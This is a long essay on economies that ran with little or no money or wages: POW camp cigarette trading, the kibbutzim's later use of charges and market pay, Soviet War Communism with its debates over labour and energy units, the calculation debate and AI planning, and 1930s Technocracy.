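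The shop had fixed the price of each food in notes "for all time", but the foods' prices relative to one another kept changing. Suppose the shop had paid 45 notes for a tin of milk (Radford's figure) and the same for a box of raisins, when each was worth 45 cigarettes. Milk then rises to 50 cigarettes and raisins fall to 20. Men with notes ask for milk, but men with milk keep it or sell it elsewhere, so the shop soon has only raisins. The notes are still fully backed by food at the official prices, but 45 notes now buy a box worth 20 cigarettes, so each note is worth less than half a cigarette. Much the same happened in the camp, where the shop filled up with dried fruit, chocolate and sugar that the restaurant could not buy.

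Correcting the prices would not have been easy. If the shop had cut raisins to 20 notes a box, each box would have redeemed only 20 of the 45 notes issued against it, leaving 25 unbacked. Raising the price of milk could have covered those 25 only while the shop still had milk. Making notes redeemable only for a fixed basket of foods, such as milk and raisins together, would have stopped holders from picking out the underpriced ones. But the shop would then have had to keep every item in stock, which was hardly possible once the parcels shrank.

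The issuers eventually redeemed the notes for cups of coffee and prunes. Radford insisted that the currency was "sound" and that holders had lost choice but no market value. Anyone who had paid a full cigarette for a note in June would find that hard to accept.

Captain Eric Horton was a prisoner at Oflag 79, near Brunswick, which was very probably Radford's last camp, since the dates of the bombing and of liberation match. In *Diary 1944~1945*, he recorded on 4 January 1945 that he had found eight "BMs" in his cheque book and used them, with some sugar, to go to a show that served meat rolls and coffee. Four days later he worked out that his partner Jock, with whom he shared his meals, owed him 17 BM over a can of sugar. Hardly anyone would take the notes by then, but Horton was still counting in them.

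### The failure of price controls

Alongside the notes, the camp tried to fix prices. The medical officer wanted to stop prisoners selling too much of their food, and the restaurant, which held stocks, wanted stable prices. The shop published a scale of recommended prices, and its staff could cross out any notice with a price more than 5 percent off the scale. Many prisoners approved because they felt everything had a "just price", roughly what it fetched when cigarettes were plentiful.

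The price scale worked while the restaurant bought heavily and kept prices close to it. After August the officers raised and lowered it with the general price level, but they kept the ratios between food prices the same, because the Bully Mark prices fixed them. More and more sales therefore moved to a black market, and the officers eventually gave up the scale.

Some men argued for keeping prices high in winter, so that men with many cigarettes would have to spend more of them. Radford replied that somebody was always willing to sell for less. In every shortage the men also debated whether non-smokers should get a cigarette ration at all, but rations stayed equal, whereas food banks later received credits according to need.

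### Prisoners who already knew money

The camp is a small and peculiar case. The men traded food, clothing and a few services. They had no land or machines to buy and did not have to save for old age, so cigarettes were tested as a store of value only over weeks or months. Officers could give orders about trade, and everyone expected to go home to an economy with wages and pounds.

As cigarettes ran out near the end of the war, the prisoners turned to money that they expected to be good afterwards. The Red Cross cigarettes ran out in January 1945 and the food parcels in February. Laundries closed or asked for pounds or marks. Pegasus Archive's *Oflag 79* reproduces a report by the senior British officer, Colonel W.D.E. Brown, who disliked trading but could not suppress it. He wrote that 100 cigarettes commonly sold for 40 pounds, and that the highest price was probably a pound for one cigarette.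 Buyers paid with cheques on British banks, written on odd pieces of paper, and Brown doubted that the banks would honour them all.

Economics textbooks use Radford's article to illustrate how money emerges from barter. Berg, in *Was “Cigarette-Money” in World War II POW Camps a Case of Commodity*, objects that the prisoners had all grown up with money and were recreating something they knew. This seems right, and it weakens the article as support for Menger's account. The objection matters less for an economy that loses wages, because people there would also already know money.

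Berg also compares nicotine addiction to taxes. A taxpayer always needs some of the state's currency, and a smoker always needs some cigarettes, so a non-smoker can safely accept them as payment. The comparison is good, and it extends to the supply, since smoking took cigarettes out of circulation as taxes do money. His claim that bribes to the guards also worked like taxes is weaker. It comes from the legal scholar Christine Desan's *Coin Reconsidered* (2010), which suggested that cigarettes may have been the only thing guards reliably accepted. But another account in NZETC lists cocoa, tea, coffee, chocolate and soap among the bribes, and Radford knew of a German driver who gave a loaf for a bar of chocolate.

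Desan's main argument is harder to answer. A society normally has to settle who gets what, who pays for the guards and the food, and what will serve as money. In the camp, the Germans and the Red Cross had settled all of this before anyone traded, and the Red Cross delivered the currency free and in standard units. The camp is therefore good evidence that people with equal incomes and no wages will use money, but it is no evidence about how they would come to have equal incomes, because the prisoners never had to persuade any owners to fill their parcels.

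Radford's last paragraph comes close to Musk's forecast. American troops reached the camp on 12 April 1945, and he wrote that the arrival of plenty demonstrated that "with infinite means economic organisation and activity would be redundant". He was probably half joking, and the troops ended the camp and the shortage together, so nobody could see whether well-fed prisoners would have stopped trading. The camp's earlier history is better evidence. Trade was brisk and well organised in the summer of 1944, when food and cigarettes were plentiful, and shrank towards barter as both ran out. At least between hunger and modest comfort, the prisoners used money more when they had more to trade.

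## The kibbutz: communities that did without wages and internal money

Radford's fellow prisoners received equal parcels and were soon trading them for cigarettes. Members of the Israeli kibbutzim, rural communes that Jewish settlers founded from 1910 onwards, also received roughly equal shares, but for decades they used no money among themselves. They worked, usually for long hours, so a kibbutz was not a society without labour. But nobody's income depended on the work they did, and when most kibbutzim later brought money back, they did so only partly for reasons related to work.

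### Life without a wage

Kislev, in *Agricultural Cooperatives in Israel*, traces the kibbutz to twelve young people who took over part of a failed farm by the Sea of Galilee in 1910. There were 127 kibbutzim by 1947 and 266 by 2011. In the classic form, members owned no property. A couple had one small room, ate in a common dining hall and sent their washing to a common laundry. In the strictest kibbutzim, members did not even own their clothes and wore whatever they got from the general pool that week. Members worked where the community needed them, and those with outside jobs handed their salaries to the kibbutz.

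The kibbutz used the national currency to sell milk, crops and later factory goods, buy machinery and borrow from banks. Inside the kibbutz, members had no cash, so they could not save for old age or leave anything to their children. They relied on the kibbutz to look after them, and anyone who left took away very little.

Kibbutz members ate hot dinners from shared dishes, which they could not carry away and swap as prisoners did with tins of milk. *The collective and the individual in contemporary kibbutz dining rooms* (Avieli, 2012) draws on fieldwork in three kibbutzim between 2006 and 2009, where older members described a system called table-filling. Each person who arrived took the next free seat, and the servers brought food only when all eight places were full. Diners chose neither their company nor their meal. A kibbutz that gave out goods by need could also leave out cigarettes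 for a non-smoker, which the Red Cross could not do, so its members had less to swap.

### Reputation in place of money

Wallace named a small kibbutz as a place where people might manage without coins. Kocherlakota's theorem explains this by showing that shared knowledge of what people have done can replace money. A cook who doesn't like oranges can still feed an orange picker, because everyone in the kibbutz knows who picks the oranges.

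This takes a small group. Most people can keep track of the 299 other members in a kibbutz of 300. Around 2010 the average kibbutz had about 440 members, and the largest had just over 1,000. The early settlers argued over whether to form one big kibbutz, but never tried it. Much of the work was also easy to watch. Orange pickers, for example, could count each other's bags, and workmates were neighbours who met again at supper. *Law in the Kibbutz* describes public opinion as a sanction strong enough to control members' behaviour, because they had learned from childhood to care what their peers thought. A veteran of Degania, the first kibbutz, remembered a man who shirked. Nobody said a word to him, but the mood around him in the dining hall that evening made him leave the next morning.

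In Dentler's version of the theorem, a person marked as bad in the record gets nothing from then on, but kibbutzim went on feeding shirkers and rarely expelled anyone, partly because that would have meant expelling a whole family. Shirkers lost other people's respect, while good workers could expect posts such as farm manager. Software could keep the same record for millions of people, but a bad mark from strangers is probably easier to live with than silence from the people one eats with.

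Reputation seems to have worked well for effort that others could easily see, such as turning up at the cowshed, but less well for effort that was harder to see, such as how hard an engineer was thinking. In all four censuses between 1961 and 1995, kibbutz members worked longer weekly hours than other Jewish Israelis, both urban and rural. But in a 2005 survey, members of kibbutzim with equal sharing rated the work ethic around them lower than members of less equal kibbutzim did, even where the communities were similarly rich. They also rated the social atmosphere higher.

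Kibbutz members had also chosen this life, or at least chosen to stay in it. Kislev cites estimates that 80 percent of those who joined eventually left. Those who stayed were presumably the people best suited to being watched by their neighbours, so a few hundred people picked at random might do much worse.

### From the shared dish to the cash desk

At first, the kibbutzim moved away from goods in kind without giving up equality. As they became richer in the 1960s and 1970s, they let members spend allowances on clothes, furniture and other needs. Jewish Virtual Library describes a monthly allowance based on family size, regardless of job, that members could spend only on particular things such as clothing, newspapers and holidays. By 1991, members were demanding money to buy their own goods instead of taking what the kibbutz issued, "from teacups to television sets" (Los Angeles Times, 1991).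 Kibbutzim later introduced cash budgets for meals and electricity, which members could spend inside or outside the kibbutz, according to the kibbutz researcher Palgi in *Kibbutz*.

Giving members money instead of goods can make them better off without the kibbutz spending more. Suppose a kibbutz buys each member a shirt for 100 shekels and a concert ticket for 100. One member has plenty of shirts and would rather go to two concerts. Another dislikes music. If each gets 200 shekels instead, both can buy what they prefer. A committee could in principle find out what 300 people prefer, but it would have to ask them again every time their tastes changed. Kislev remarks that "to each according to his needs" meant in practice that others decided what a member needed, even if they did so democratically.

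The second reason was waste. If one of 300 members leaves a heater running and uses 30 shekels' worth of power, her share of the cost is a tenth of a shekel. Unless somebody notices, she has almost no reason to switch it off.

Most kibbutzim replaced table-filling in the dining hall with self-service, which let people choose their food, company and mealtime but made such waste harder to notice. Avieli heard from a former dining-room manager that when eight people shared a dish, anyone who took too much got teased for it, and not entirely as a joke. At the buffet, without others watching, people loaded their plates and threw good food away. Dog owners put out boxes labelled with their dogs' names for the leftovers. Members then began to carry dinner home in plastic boxes. At Tipa, a kibbutz that still shared everything, the catering manager locked the refrigerators because he feared the kibbutz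 would go bankrupt.

Charging brought consumption down, although the evidence from the kibbutzim is thin. Green Left's *The kibbutz under pressure* describes a kibbutz that worked out the average electricity use for each size of household and paid members that sum in cash. Those who used less kept the difference, and those who used more paid extra. The kibbutz's power use fell by 30 percent in a year. Kislev mentions a report that electricity bills in the residential area of another kibbutz fell by 40 percent. Neither figure comes with a comparison group, so a mild winter could account for part of the fall. But a Swedish experiment suggests that an effect of roughly this size is plausible. A housing company stopped including unlimited electricity in the rent of some 800 flats and compared them with about 1,000 others whose tenants already paid for their own power. Consumption fell by about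 25 percent and stayed lower.

The figure for food is weaker. Avieli reports a claim by a kibbutz movement official that garbage fell by 75 percent in dining halls that charged for meals. If a hall used to cook 100 kilos a day and throw away 20, a 75 percent drop would save 15 kilos. Some of the drop may also be garbage that moved to people's homes when they started cooking there.

Charging for meals created new problems. The dining halls needed cashiers, portion sizes and two price lists, one for members and a higher one for non-members. At Kibbutz Dagan, a small bowl counted as one portion and a large bowl as two, so members packed two portions into a small bowl. A mother there shouted at the cashier because her daughter, who was on a diet, had taken a couple of chips and been charged for a full portion. For some members the loss was more than financial. One man said he felt as if he had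 lost a limb when his kibbutz voted to charge for meals.

None of this required unequal incomes. Under the electricity scheme, households of the same size received the same sum whatever work their members did. Charging for electricity only made them weigh it against other things.

### Debt, departures and unequal pay

Debt was a major reason that kibbutzim later introduced differential pay. Inflation made borrowing very cheap in the 1970s. Kislev writes that the real interest rate on commercial credit was minus 11 percent in 1979, so borrowers repaid less in purchasing power than they had received. Many kibbutzim, though they used no money internally, borrowed heavily from outside to build factories and larger homes. In 1985 the government stopped the inflation by fixing prices and wages and restricting credit, and real interest rates jumped to 30 or 40 percent. At 35 percent, an unpaid debt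 of 100 grows to 246 in three years. The kibbutzim eventually had to repay about 30 percent of what they owed, and the banks, the government and other creditors absorbed the rest.

The debts hit some kibbutzim much harder than others, and Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, used that difference to study what sustains equal sharing. He found that the most productive members were the most likely to leave, and that a kibbutz's wealth helped it keep its members and stay equal. Suppose three members produce 100, 100 and 160 a year. An equal share is 120, and the third member could earn 160 in Tel Aviv. If the common property is worth another 50 a year to each member, she gets 170 by staying, so she stays. If debt cuts that 50 to 10, she gets only 130 and has good reason to leave. If she does, the equal share for the other two falls to 100.

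In a linked census sample of 1,577 people who lived in a kibbutz in 1983, 343 had left by 1995. The educated and skilled were more likely to leave, and this tendency was stronger than among other rural Israelis who moved to cities. The few who joined in those years had earned about 20 percent less beforehand than people who stayed outside. Belief mattered too, since kibbutzim in the more socialist of the two main federations were almost 20 percentage points more likely to keep equal sharing.

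From the late 1990s, one kibbutz after another began to pay members according to what their work would earn on the market. *The Effect of Labor Market Liberalization on Political Behavior* (Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues, 2022) uses about 14,600 survey responses from 240 kibbutzim between 1993 and 2011 to compare members of kibbutzim that reformed early with similar members of those that reformed later. After the reform, members reported a better work ethic and higher living standards. They became more supportive of unequal pay and less supportive of joint ownership of the means of production, but also more supportive of a safety net for weaker members.

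The evidence is fairly good, though it relies on what people said about their own communities. Opinions also began to shift about two years before the change in pay, when the debates usually started, so part of the effect may come from the debates rather than the change itself. High-school students in the reformed kibbutzim also got better grades and dropped out less often, as one would expect if education had started to raise earnings. This result does not depend on opinion surveys.

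By the end of 2010, 193 of 264 kibbutzim had reformed. Some did so cautiously. Degania, for example, capped the gap between its lowest and highest paid at around 25 percent, according to C.A.L.L. (2011), a newsletter about communes. Reformed kibbutzim tax their earners to support members in need, but many pensioners say they get too little. They had spent their working lives without savings because they understood that the kibbutz would provide for them.

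### If nobody's work were needed

If machines did all the work, it would no longer matter whether equal sharing made kibbutz members lazy, and paying better workers more would serve no purpose. Skilled members would have no higher wage to leave for elsewhere. But a member who owned a productive machine could still take it to Tel Aviv and keep all the income from it. The classic kibbutz prevented this by owning everything in common, which is harder to arrange once people have private fortunes. Debt would also remain a danger for any community that borrowed from outsiders.

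Members would still leave the heater running, and the one who wanted two concerts would still have a shirt he didn't need. Kibbutzim that never adopted differential pay offer a partial test of this. *קיבוצים שיתופים* (Getz, 2018) counted 45 of them at the end of 2017. *קיבוצים שיתופים ושיזוריים* (Getz and Goldemberg, 2026), a University of Haifa survey, found 33 at the end of 2025, an eighth of all kibbutzim. In seven of these, new members live on reformed terms while veterans keep the old ones. Among the 33 kibbutzim, 21 charge for meals in the dining hall, 19 for electricity and 7 for water. At least 14 of the 26 purely communal kibbutzim therefore charge for meals and at least 12 for electricity, even if all seven mixed ones charge for both.

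The meal charges in those communal kibbutzim limit waste and let people who would rather cook at home spend their food budget on groceries. They can't be meant to reward effort, because members' budgets don't depend on their jobs, apart from extras such as pay for weekend shifts in some places. The other 12 still serve meals free. At Bar'am, near the Lebanese border, C.A.L.L. reported around 2010 that 90 percent of the community ate three free meals a day in the dining hall, and that the food was excellent.

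## Soviet Russia's attempt to abolish money, 1918 to 1924

A kibbutz could do without money internally partly because everyone outside used it. When deciding whether to grow cotton or oranges, its members could look up what each would sell for. The Bolsheviks, who seized power in Russia in November 1917, tried to run a whole country without money and lost the guidance of prices. We can learn little about life without labour from their experience, because they made people work, but it is the largest test so far of whether officials with plans can replace prices.

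### What the Bolsheviks did

Historians call the policies of mid-1918 to early 1921 War Communism. While fighting a civil war, the government requisitioned grain from peasants, tried to ban private trade and nationalised almost all industry.

The government started with the banks. According to Ruziev, in *Money in the Early Years of the Soviet Union*, Red Guards occupied the State Bank within days of the revolution, and the government soon merged the private banks into it. The new People's Bank cleared payments and made short-term loans until the state budget took over all lending, which left it little to do but keep books. In January 1920 the government closed it and gave its accounts to a department of the finance ministry. The minister explained that finance "should not exist in a socialist community".

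From August 1918, state factories had to deliver their output to the head office of their branch of industry, which recorded it in roubles without any cash changing hands. Inflation soon made these rouble entries meaningless, so clerks used pre-war prices or simply listed the goods that each side had supplied (Tartarin 1980, *Le blé, le temps, l'énergie*). From 1919 the state mainly tracked goods in physical terms.

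Wages were also paid mostly in goods. Ruziev puts the share at 93 percent or slightly more, but dates this to early 1920 in one passage and to 1921 in another. In Moscow and Petrograd a heavy labourer's ration was four times that of a "bourgeois". From May 1919 children under 14 ate free. In late 1920 the government also stopped charging for basic rations, municipal housing, water, electricity, post and rail travel.

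By then industry produced about a fifth of what it had in 1913, and farms almost two thirds. Ruziev thinks the attack on money contributed a good deal to this collapse, but it is hard to say how much. Factory output had already fallen by a third by 1917, and Russia then lost territory that held two fifths of its industrial resources under the peace treaty with Germany, according to 1914-1918-online's *War Communism* (2014). The civil war also cut the big cities off from much of their grain. The output figures are therefore weak evidence against a moneyless economy, and what people did to get food is better evidence.

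### Doctrine or emergency?

The historian E.H. Carr thought that war and printing money destroyed the rouble, and that the theory that communism needs no money came afterwards as an excuse. Plenty supports this view. Inflation was out of control before the government had abolished anything, and a state that can't buy grain with its money has to take it or barter for it.

Tartarin disagrees. He shows that Lenin, Nikolai Bukharin and other leading Bolsheviks had discussed abolishing money before War Communism, as socialists had for generations. The Bolsheviks also had a theoretical reason. In barter, anyone who sells also buys. With money, a shoemaker can sell his boots and keep the cash, leaving the baker who expected to sell to him with unsold bread. Karl Marx thought that this gap between selling and buying made economic crises possible. A plan that sent boots and bread directly to their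 users would remove the gap.

Some Bolsheviks welcomed the inflation. In 1920 Yevgeni Preobrazhensky, an economist and party leader, praised the printing press as a machine gun that had fired on the bourgeois order from behind. The politician Grigory Zinoviev admitted that the rouble's fall was hard to bear, but said Russia had a way out because it was moving towards abolishing money altogether.

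Both readings are partly right, but the timing supports Tartarin on one point. Between October 1920 and January 1921, when the government had nearly won the civil war, it cancelled rents, fares and payments among state bodies. The wartime emergency therefore explains the requisitioning of grain in 1918 much better than it explains free telephones in 1920.

These measures also meant that fewer and fewer people needed roubles to pay the state. Innes had argued that people value a government's tokens because they owe it taxes. The Soviet government took grain instead of money taxes and stopped charging for most of its services, while it kept printing notes.

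### What people used instead

Rations never covered what people needed. By 1921 the illegal market supplied an estimated 65 to 70 percent of the food necessary for survival, according to 1914-1918-online. "Bagmen" carried sacks of flour from the villages, and people traded openly on Moscow's Sukharevka Square. Workers sold parts they stole from their factories, and some factories paid them partly in the goods they made. Moscow and Petrograd lost between half and two thirds of their inhabitants, many of whom went to the countryside to find food.

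Nove (1990), in *War Communism*, insists that the government only "sought" to ban trade and "tried" to control production. He cites the Bolshevik economist Lev Kritsman, who claimed that a larger proportion of the people engaged in trade than ever before in history.

People soon began using rye, flour, salt, sunflower oil, kerosene and cloth as money in different places, and regular barter settled into fairly stable rates. Early in 1920 a kilogram of soap traded for a kilogram of raw fat, and 100 kilograms of flax for six metres of cloth. Peasants widely counted in "rye roubles". So did the state's own fuel and timber industries, which kept accounts in rye until 1922 and converted them into paper roubles at the current price of grain. Radford's prisoners later used cigarettes in much the same way.

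### How money came back

In March 1921, after peasant revolts and a mutiny at the Kronstadt naval base, Lenin announced the New Economic Policy. A tax in kind replaced requisitioning, and private trade became legal again. Lenin now said that abolishing money would be "the work of many years", because the state would first have to organise distribution to hundreds of millions of people.

Legal trade needed a currency that people could trust. The State Bank reopened in November 1921 and in 1922 began issuing the chervonets, a note worth ten pre-war gold roubles and backed by gold and foreign currency. For more than a year it circulated beside the old paper money, the *sovznak* or "Soviet token". Siegelbaum writes in *Currency Reform* that the sovznak had fallen to a millionth of the pre-war rouble by October 1922. The bank issued chervontsy in limited amounts and only for certain financial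 transactions, so most people still had to shop with sovznaks, which lost value while they held them.

In February 1924 the government made the new money the only legal currency and retired the sovznaki of the 1923 issue at 50,000 to one. About 809 quadrillion sovznaki were then in circulation. The government also began to collect the peasants' tax in money instead of grain, which, on the state theory, should have helped to make the notes acceptable. But the gold backing and the end of the old paper issue came at about the same time, so we can't tell which of the three mattered most.

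The Communist International, the worldwide union of communist parties, still listed the abolition of money among its aims in 1928. The Khmer Rouge abolished money in Cambodia in 1975, emptied the cities and forced the population to work in the countryside for communal rations. Well over a million people died of hunger, disease, overwork or execution before Vietnam overthrew the regime in 1979. Cambodians traded in rice and gold until the new government brought back the riel in 1980.

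### Grain, labour or energy

While the rouble was useless as a measure of value, Soviet economists debated what unit to use instead. The statistician Stanislav Strumilin illustrated the problem by asking whether the country should build 20 locomotives and 300 wagons or 30 locomotives and 200 wagons. Quantities alone can't settle the choice, because neither plan has more of both.

The same thing happens with two ways of doing one job. Suppose a planner wants 100 hectares ploughed, and can use horses or a tractor. (The figures are invented, but the proportions are not absurd.)

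| | Horses | Tractor |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 300 days | 50 days |
| Grain | 6 tonnes | none |
| Kerosene | none | 3 tonnes |
| Total counted in grain | 9 tonnes | 6.5 tonnes |
| Total counted in labour | 420 days | 140 days |
| Total counted in energy | 25 MWh | 36 MWh |

The planner can't choose between the horses and the tractor from the top three rows alone, because the horses save kerosene and the tractor saves labour and grain. Adding these up requires a common unit.

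Counting in grain, as with the rye rouble, relies on the rates at which people barter. If a tonne of kerosene trades for 2 tonnes of grain and a day's work for 10 kilograms, the tractor is cheaper than horses. If kerosene ran short and its rate rose to 5 tonnes, the tractor would cost 15.5 tonnes and horses would be cheaper. This comparison is right only because people still trade kerosene for grain. A government that succeeded in suppressing the market would have only last year's rates to use. The value of grain also changes with the harvest. After a bad one, a factory that owes 10 tonnes of rye has to give up far more of its own goods to pay.

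The agricultural economist Alexander Chayanov wanted no common unit. He proposed to treat Russia as one enormous peasant household and plan in kilograms and cubic metres, matching needs directly with the capacity to produce. In *Wheat, Time, Energy*, the English title of Tartarin's thesis, "wheat" refers to this kind of accounting in kind, not to a grain currency. To compare two farms, Chayanov scored each farm's use of every input against a norm and took a weighted average. Strumilin pointed out that the weights were arbitrary. Buildings, stocks, materials and fuel, for example, counted for a quarter. Weighting fuel relative to labour in effect sets a relative price for them, but one that nobody has actually paid.

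Strumilin preferred to count labour. His unit, the *tred*, was the value of what a worker on the lowest grade produces in a normal day if he meets his norm. Other goods are valued by the labour needed to make them, so if a tonne of grain takes 20 days and a tonne of kerosene 30, the tractor is clearly the better choice. Skilled work has to be converted into simple labour, and Eugen Varga, a Hungarian economist who had moved to Moscow, suggested doing this by training time. If someone trains for 10 years and then works for 40, each hour counts as 1 + 10/40, or 1.25 hours of simple labour.

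The labour unit misleads when something other than labour is scarce. Three tonnes of kerosene count as 90 days' work whether fuel is plentiful or nearly gone. The labour accounts show a saving even if the tractor uses fuel that the hospital needs for its lamps.

The Welsh mill owner and social reformer Robert Owen had met a similar problem almost ninety years earlier. In 1832 he opened a labour exchange in London, where craftsmen brought in goods and were paid in notes for the hours of work they had put in. They could spend the notes on other goods in the store. Customers bought whatever was underpriced and left the rest, so the shelves filled with things nobody wanted, and the exchange closed in 1834. The prisoners' Bully Marks would fail for much the same reason, because their shop also fixed prices without regard to what people wanted.

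Another Soviet economist, Kerve, revived Owen's notes in 1921 but changed them to carry the worker's name and address. These vouchers would count as credits rather than money, because workers could spend them in shops but nobody could pass them on. Two draft decrees on a labour unit reached a committee of the finance ministry, but the government never put either into practice.

A labour unit would be almost useless in an economy where machines do the work. If robots plough the field, grow the grain and pump the kerosene, both methods take zero days of labour, and so does everything else the machines make. If one mechanic still spent a morning on the tractor, the accounts would include his morning but not the kerosene. Nobody would earn vouchers either. At most, the unit could measure the few things people still do for each other, such as cutting hair or playing in a string quartet.

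Energy would still be scarce in an AI economy. Two Soviet economists, Smit and Klepikov, proposed valuing goods by the energy spent on producing them. *Wheat, Time, Energy* describes this as a generalisation of the labour unit for a period that glorified machines, and adds that it left no trace in Soviet economic thought, though American engineers took up a related idea in the 1930s. In the ploughing example, valuing by energy reverses the result and favours the horses, because a tonne of grain contains about 4 megawatt-hours and a tonne of kerosene about 12, while a day's work uses only about 3 kilowatt-hours of food. But the horses eat 6 tonnes of grain, which would feed nearly thirty people for a year. Giving them that grain in a famine would be a terrible choice, yet energy accounting would favour it because it treats a calorie of bread and a calorie of kerosene as equal.

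Tartarin defends Chayanov with a point that both sides of the debate missed. A planner who knew every need and every technique could work out the best plan from quantities alone, without a common unit. Later mathematicians showed that solving such a problem also yields a number for each input, which measures how much more the economy could achieve with one more unit of it. These numbers behave like prices, though nobody pays them, so a perfectly informed planner would end up with a unit of account but no medium of exchange.

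Strumilin came close to this himself, in what Tartarin thinks was probably the first planning model to maximise the welfare of a whole society. He assumed that the benefit from each good rises with the logarithm of the labour spent on it, multiplied by a weight for how much society wants it. Total benefit is then greatest when labour is divided in proportion to the weights. With 1,000 days of work and weights of 3 for bread, 1 for boots and 1 for concerts, the planner should assign 600, 200 and 200 days. The last day spent on each good then adds the same benefit, since 3/600 = 1/200. Strumilin did not explain how anyone would find out the weights.

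### The calculation debate

Outside Russia, the question of whether an economy could be planned without money became one of the longest arguments in economics. The Austrian economist Otto Neurath had studied the war economies of 1914 to 1918, in which governments allocated steel and food directly, and thought that peacetime socialism could also plan in kind. He wanted people to compare whole plans, each with its own amounts of food, leisure and housing, and choose the one they preferred, without reducing things like horses and tractors to a single number. *Calculating without money* calls his influence on Soviet Russia decisive, although Tartarin found no proof that Chayanov had read him.

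Mises replied in 1920 that this could not work in an industrial economy. Planners can compare two whole plans, but in a modern economy they must choose among countless combinations of steel, fuel and machinery at every stage of production, and they need prices to rule out the wasteful ones. Prices for machines and raw materials form only when their owners trade them. A state that owns them all never trades them, so it has no prices to calculate with.

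The Polish economist Oskar Lange conceded in the 1930s that planners need prices but denied that they need private owners. A planning board could announce a price for kerosene and tell managers to keep their costs down. The board would raise the price if managers ordered more kerosene than there was, and lower it if kerosene piled up. Households would still earn money and spend it in shops as they liked, so Lange's reply is a defence of planning but not of abolishing money.

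Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* moved the argument from calculation to information. The facts a planner needs, he wrote, are "never for the whole society 'given' to a single mind". A shipper knows which vessel is sailing half empty this week, and a shopkeeper knows which customers will accept a substitute. Prices let people act on this knowledge without reporting it to anyone. Much of it would be out of date before a report reached the capital, and some of it people can't put into words.

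None of these arguments depends on wages. Mises's problem is how to allocate goods such as steel and kerosene, and it would be just as hard to solve in an economy where robots used them.

### Could AI plan without prices?

Computing power has weakened Mises's side of the argument. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) says that even opponents of planning now accept that computation should not be an issue, and that the harder objection is that a planner can't know what to produce. Chile tried to plan with computers in the early 1970s through Project Cybersyn, which collected factory reports in near real time. The British academics Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell later argued that modern computers could plan a whole economy in physical units and hours of labour.

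An exception is *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (2026), which turns Mises's problem into the formal question of whether any allocation achieves a given policy objective in a given economy. The paper proves that this question is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. This is less damaging to planners than it sounds, because they need only a decent answer for one actual economy, just as programmers regularly check particular programs even though no method can check them all. The paper does not rule out an all-knowing planner.

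Hayek's argument is harder to dismiss. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) examines how far AI undermines it. The paper models who should own the assets when a head office works with local managers, as in a chain of cafés. If only the manager can hold the local knowledge, the manager should own the café. AI weakens the case for this by turning more of that knowledge into data the head office can copy, and by letting the head office follow more cafés at once.

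The second effect can be large. Suppose there are 100 identical cafés, and a manager working alone would get a fifth of the return on extra effort that she would get working with the head office. If the head office can follow only 10 cafés, central ownership is guaranteed to be better in the model only if coordination multiplies the return on effort more than twelvefold. If it can follow all 100, an increase of just over 20 percent is enough.

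This is a good argument that AI will make firms bigger and more centralised, but a much weaker one that anyone could do without prices. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's own examples are Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose computers told each shop in the 1980s when to mix dough, and Walmart, whose headquarters can watch sales of every item in every store. Both companies plan centrally, but they learn what to make from what customers pay for. If the cookies were free, the company would see how many people took one, but it would not know what they would have given up to get it.

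In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) put a planner and a market into the same simulated economy of 150 sectors. The planner's average welfare loss was 0.10, against 0.31 for the market and 0.27 for an improved version of the market. He warns against drawing strong conclusions from these results. The planner knew which inputs each sector needed, while the simulated firms did not use that information, and about 41 percent of sectors in a typical run had no firm. The planner also received a noisy signal of what people wanted. This assumption favours the planner, since Hayek disputed that a planner could get such a signal.

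If a planner simply asks people what they want, they have reason to exaggerate because they lose nothing by it, and most would say that both the coat and the concert ticket are very important to them. Their answers become informative when they have a limited budget and must give up one thing for another. Lange's shops and Kerve's vouchers would both set such a budget, and American food banks later used one when they bid for supplies with credits. All three systems need prices but not wages.

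An AI that knows someone well might predict her choices without asking her to pay for anything. The economist Daron Acemoglu doubts that this would be enough. In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, which the Khaleej Times reprinted as *Would AI-enabled communism work*, he quotes Hayek's remark that the knowledge Hayek had in mind "cannot enter into statistics", and infers that even a very powerful language model could not handle it. He infers this too quickly, since a language model learns from conversations as well as statistics. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig more cautiously suggest that machines may always struggle to learn human preferences perfectly, especially unusual ones, but expect them to get better at it.

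An AI could probably predict demand for bread and heating well enough without prices, since a town clearly wants both. Its predictions would be less reliable for unusual tastes and for new goods that people have never had a chance to choose. Even an AI that knew exactly what everyone wanted would still lack Strumilin's weights, because somebody has to decide how much each want should count.

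## Energy certificates: the Technocracy plan of the 1930s

The idea of valuing goods by energy was not adopted in Soviet Russia, but it was front-page news in the United States in the winter of 1932 to 1933. Preachers and radio comedians also talked about Technocracy, a plan to let engineers run North American industry and to replace the dollar with energy certificates. The Technocrats believed that machines were ending wage work, so they had to explain how people would get goods without wages.

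The Technocrats' leader, Howard Scott, called himself an engineer but had no degree. *The Technocrats 1919-1967* (Adair, 1970) describes him haranguing people in Greenwich Village in the 1920s about energy as the basis of civilisation. In 1932 Scott directed an Energy Survey at Columbia University, where unemployed draftsmen charted a century of American production, employment and energy use. He worked with M. King Hubbert, a young geophysicist who later became famous for predicting when American oil production would peak. Hubbert wrote most of Technocracy Inc.'s *Technocracy Study Course* (1934), the textbook that sets out the plan.

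### Why the Technocrats gave up on wages

Their argument was arithmetical. An industry's total hours of work equal its output times the hours needed per unit. Around 1830 a miner needed about 12 hours to dig a ton of coal. By the early 1930s the American average was 1.33 hours, and strip mines needed about half an hour. Total hours can still rise if output grows fast enough. When hours per ton fall by a third, doubling output raises total hours by a third, but increasing output by only 20 percent leaves total hours a fifth lower.

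According to the *Technocracy Study Course*, American industry as a whole passed this turning point around January 1920, and hours would keep falling from then on. Car makers, for example, employed the most people in 1923 but made the most cars in 1929. The *Technocracy Study Course* concluded that paying people by the hour had distributed goods tolerably well, but would leave goods unsold and factories idle once hours became unimportant.

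A reviewer in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Hanover Browsing* checked the trends in March 1933 and found some support for them, but thought that Scott's group had exaggerated its more spectacular figures. Later employment did not follow the forecast. Nearly twice as many Americans worked in manufacturing in 1979 as in 1920, and many more found jobs in shops, offices and hospitals. Hubbert was unimpressed by such jobs, and Resilience's *Hubbert’s Prescription for Survival, A Steady State Economy* quotes him saying in later life that most employment "is merely pushing paper around".

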